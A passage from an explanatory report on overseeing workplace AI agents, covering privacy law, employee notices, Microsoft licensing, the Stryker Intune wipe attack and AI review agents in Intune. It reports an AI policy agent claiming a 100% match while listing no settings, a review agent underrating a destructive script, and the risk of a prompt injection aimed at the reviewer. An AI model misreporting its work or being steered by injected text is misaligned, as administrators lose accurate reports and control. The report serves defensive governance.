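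The employer must also collect no more than its purpose requires, a principle called *data minimisation*. To find unapproved agents, it needs the name of the tool and perhaps the service the tool contacts. Canale and Soulis designed their detector to record little else, and it never records the content of requests. A full transcript is hard to justify for this purpose. It is easier to justify for investigating incidents, particularly if the company deletes transcripts after a fixed period and opens one only in response to an alert. But nobody knows in advance which session an investigator will need, so protecting privacy conflicts with keeping good records.

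Employers have to tell employees about the collection. If the monitoring is likely to put employees' rights at high risk, the employer must also carry out a *data protection impact assessment*, which examines whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis think a company should assume it needs one for a sensor that runs on every laptop every hour. The assessment might, for example, lead a company that only wants a list of installed products to scan once a day instead.

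French law, which Canale and Soulis count among the strictest, adds other duties. Employers must tell employees about a device before using it to collect personal information about them. Employers with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult the *works council*, a body of elected staff representatives, before introducing any means of monitoring employees' work. The council can't veto the plan, but the consultation takes time. The French data protection authority considers permanent surveillance generally excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would do. A company that turned on full transcripts for all its French staff on the day it bought an agent would take a considerable legal risk.

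US employers have much more freedom. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts the interception of messages, but its exceptions for consent and ordinary business use cover much of the monitoring that companies do on their own computers. Employers commonly get consent by having new employees sign a policy, which is often sufficient in the United States but would count for little under the GDPR. No general federal law requires private employers to consult a works council or assess the impact of monitoring. Some states go further. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and have them acknowledge it, and California's privacy law gives employees of larger companies rights over the data their employer holds about them.

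### Should employees know when a scan finds an agent?

Canale and Soulis quote Microsoft's guidance for deploying its discovery tools as saying that "end users are not notified or affected". Their own detector opens a window when it finds an agent, with a notice that refers to the company's policy and the approved alternatives. The employee has to acknowledge the notice, and the detector records which version of the text they acknowledged. The notice returns at every scan while the agent remains, so acknowledging it doesn't amount to permission.

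The main argument for a notice is that many people break the rules without knowing them, as with older shadow IT. A message at the moment of use may be all they need. It also lets the company show later that it informed them, which silent discovery doesn't.

There are also good arguments for not notifying employees. A company that wants to know how common shadow agents are will get a more accurate count if counting doesn't change employees' behaviour. Without notices, a false alarm wastes only the administrators' time, whereas a mistaken notice tells an innocent employee that they may have broken a rule. People also stop reading messages they see too often, and in the version that Canale and Soulis evaluated, the notice reappears even when the only agent on the laptop is approved. If 1,000 employees each spent ten seconds on eight notices a day, the company would lose about 22 hours of work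 daily, mostly to notices sent to people who had done nothing wrong.

European employers have to tell staff that they scan, whether or not a window appears when the scan finds something. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the window can't replace that general information, so the choice between scanning silently and showing a window depends mostly on which changes behaviour.

Nobody has published a field study of either approach. A company could run one by showing notices in a random half of its departments, scanning the rest silently, and counting the unapproved agents in both groups after three months. Until somebody does, the order that Canale and Soulis recommend seems sensible. The company consults its staff, scans silently for a few weeks to find false alarms and complete its list of approved tools, and then turns on the notices. The notices should probably be limited to unapproved agents.

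### Licences and labour

Microsoft sells most of its controls in bundles. Its two main plans for large companies, Microsoft 365 E3 and E5, both include Intune, and Microsoft added more advanced Intune tools to them in 2026. Discovering and protecting local agents requires the higher tier of Defender, according to Miller. E5 includes that tier. Microsoft licenses Agent 365 per user and includes it in a newer plan, E7. The prices below are Microsoft's announced US list prices for 2026, before discounts.

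| Licence | Price per user per month | What it adds for overseeing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E3 | $39 | Device management through Intune |
| Microsoft 365 E5 | $60 | Discovery and protection of local agents through Defender |
| Agent 365 | $15 | The agent registry and its controls |
| Microsoft 365 E7 | $99 | All of the above, plus Microsoft's Copilot assistant |

A company with 1,000 employees on E3 would pay an extra $432,000 a year to move them all to E5 and add Agent 365. Much of that would pay for things unrelated to agents, so the figure overstates the cost of oversight. Agent 365 alone would cost $180,000 a year. Microsoft recommends a licence for everyone who uses, owns, manages or sponsors an agent that Agent 365 manages, so the cost grows with the number of these people, even if they share a few agents.

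Miller notes that companies with another vendor's EDR product can't use Defender's discovery and protection for local agents. Such a company has to replace a sensor that may work well or buy a separate tool. Model providers also charge for oversight. Anthropic, for instance, provides session transcripts only to customers on its Enterprise plan.

Canale and Soulis's detector is open source, so a company pays only for labour, but that can be considerable. They found that packaging the detector for Intune was more work than building it. For example, Windows doesn't let a program running under the system account open a window on an employee's screen, so they had to start a second program under the employee's account to show the notice.

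The time needed to review alerts depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 employees and 20 wrongly blocked actions a day, spending 15 minutes on each would take five hours a day, or most of one person's job, for false alarms alone. A company that can't spare that person should turn on fewer alerts, because alerts that nobody reads cost money and reduce privacy without protecting anything.

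### Companies without an IT department

A firm with twelve employees is unlikely to read Defender alerts or maintain a registry. It can still take a few inexpensive measures that need only occasional attention. It can choose one agent for everybody, turn on the agent's built-in limits, and give staff ordinary accounts without administrator rights. It can set its email service to require the owner's approval before any outside application gets access to a mailbox. It should also keep backups under an account that no agent uses. These measures won't reveal a shadow agent, but they reduce the harm one can do.

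Many small firms pay a *managed service provider*, an outside company that runs the computers of many clients, for skills they couldn't afford alone. But a security failure at one provider can reach all of its clients. In July 2021, attackers spread ransomware through Kaseya's remote-management software, which many such providers used. Kaseya estimated that the attack affected up to 1,500 businesses, most of them clients of such providers.

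### An attack through the management console

Large companies face the same kind of risk with their own device management consoles. An enrolled laptop carries out instructions from the console because they come from the company, so anyone who controls the console effectively controls every enrolled computer.

On 11 March 2026, an attack disrupted the internal Microsoft systems of Stryker, a US medical technology company with more than 53,000 employees. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), citing an anonymous source, reported that the attackers appeared to have used the remote-wipe function in Microsoft's Intune. A week later, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, cited the attack when it warned about the misuse of legitimate endpoint management software.

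MedTech Dive reported that Stryker's chief executive told investors the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops. Handala, a group linked to Iran, claimed responsibility and said the attack had hit more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026). The larger figure covers more kinds of device, but Handala had a reason to exaggerate. KrebsOnSecurity quoted a news story in which an unnamed employee said that the attack had wiped personal phones with Outlook on them. If that is right, some employees lost their own data because they had agreed to read work email on their phones.

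Stryker's ordering, shipping and manufacturing stopped or slowed for weeks, and the company did not restore operations until the first week of April. According to its *Customer Updates* (2026), its medical products remained safe to use, but some surgeries that needed patient-specific products were rescheduled because of shipping delays. Stryker first said it had found no malware, but corrected this on 23 March, saying the attackers had used a malicious file to hide their activity, though the file couldn't spread.

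Stryker gave no total for the cost of the attack. An analyst quoted by MedTech Dive estimated that the company's quarterly sales were about $317 million below what analysts had expected. According to Stryker's *2026 First Quarter Form 10-Q* (2026), higher manufacturing and supply costs, mainly from idle production time after the attack, reduced its gross margin by two percentage points. On sales of $6 billion, that is about $120 million. The company expected to recover the lost sales later in the year and kept its annual forecast.

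None of these accounts involves an AI agent, but the attack matters here because companies are now adding the limits on their agents to the same consoles. Wiped laptops are easy to notice, but an intruder who loosened the agents' rules on every laptop might go unnoticed for months while the agents kept working normally.

CISA recommends three defences. First, each administrator should have only the permissions their daily work requires, and only over the users and devices they look after. If a company divided 40,000 laptops equally among 20 administrators, someone who stole one administrator's account could reach only 2,000 of them. Second, administrators should sign in with credentials that a fake login page can't capture. Third, a second administrator should have to approve high-impact actions, including wipes, scripts and changes to other administrators' roles.

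Intune has a feature for this called Multi Admin Approval. Microsoft says that requests need approval from someone else, even when they come from the most powerful accounts. An attacker would then have to control two accounts or deceive a second person. The feature can cause delays in emergencies, because an administrator who wants to push out a stricter agent policy at night may have to wake a colleague. It also doesn't help a firm with only one administrator.

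### AI in the management console

Microsoft is also putting AI agents into Intune to help administrators. It has economic reasons to do this, but administrators do have a heavy workload. In November 2026, Microsoft argued that AI was exposing security gaps faster than even the best IT teams might be able to close them.

According to Berners in *Intune and AI Agents*, Microsoft had introduced four such agents by June and had already retired one, which looked for outdated device records. Another suggests which software flaws to fix first. The remaining two bear directly on oversight because one drafts policies and the other reviews changes. Berners, who works for a software reseller, says that since July E5 has included the computing capacity these agents need.

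The Policy Configuration Agent takes a document, such as a security standard or the company's own rules, and looks for an Intune setting that would enforce each requirement. For example, it should match a sentence that forbids USB storage to the setting that blocks USB drives. It puts the matches into a draft and separately lists any requirements that Intune can't enforce. An administrator then reviews the draft and removes whatever doesn't fit. Microsoft says the finished policy has no effect until somebody assigns it to computers or users.

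The Change Review Agent helps with Multi Admin Approval. When an administrator asks to run a script on the company's Windows computers, the agent gathers information from Intune, Defender and the company directory, then recommends approving the request, rejecting it or getting more information. Microsoft's *Use the Change Review Agent* states that an administrator always makes the final decision.

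Ben Whitmore, an expert on Microsoft's device management, tried both agents for MSEndpointMgr's *Security Copilot Agents in the Intune Admin Center* (2026). He submitted a script that tried to delete files from the Windows folder, which would damage any computer that ran it. The Change Review Agent rated the script a medium risk and recommended getting more information, while ChatGPT flagged it as dangerous. The agent's recommendation didn't change after a colleague approved the request. Whitmore concluded that the agent relied mostly on information about the request, such as the requester's risk level, and gave little weight to what the script would do.

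The Policy Configuration Agent also made a mistake that a busy administrator could miss. Whitmore gave it a US defence department rule for turning off an old browser. It reported a 100% match but listed no settings. When he described the same rule in plain English, it found suitable settings.

One person ran these few trials in March, on preview software that Microsoft may have improved since. The Change Review Agent also didn't recommend approval, and Microsoft advises careful review when the result is "Needs more info". But the trials show why administrators have to make their own judgment. Suppose the agent and the administrator each miss 10% of harmful scripts. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If the administrator just follows the agent, 10% get through, the same as with the agent alone.

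Review could become even less independent. An employee's coding agent may write the script, an AI agent in the console may review it, and a tired administrator may click "approve". If both agents use the same model, the reviewing agent may miss an error for the same reason the coding agent made it. The script could also contain a prompt injection aimed at the reviewing agent. CISA recommends requiring a second approval because it involves two people, but the rule would involve only one if Microsoft or a customer ever let such an agent give that approval.

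Microsoft says that AI in Intune helps administrators decide faster which requests for extra privileges to approve, deny or escalate. A wrong approval could let a developer, or the developer's agent, undo a carefully written policy.

Companies can reasonably let AI draft policies, sort requests and summarise scripts. They have good reason to leave a few decisions to people who have read the request itself: granting administrator rights, loosening an agent's limits, turning off logs, and wiping many computers at once or running scripts on them. Tightening a limit is less dangerous, though a bad rule can still stop people from working.

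Administrators also need records of the AI's part in each decision. Both agents currently run under an administrator's account, so their work can look like that person's. Microsoft plans to give the Policy Configuration Agent its own identity, which would make the logs clearer but also create another powerful account to protect. The Change Review Agent's logs leave out the details of its recommendations, so it is hard to find out later how often administrators disagreed with it.

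Approvers can fill part of this gap by writing their reasons in the note Intune provides for each decision. A company could also occasionally submit a script that is plainly wrong but harmless if it runs, to see whether the second administrator rejects it.
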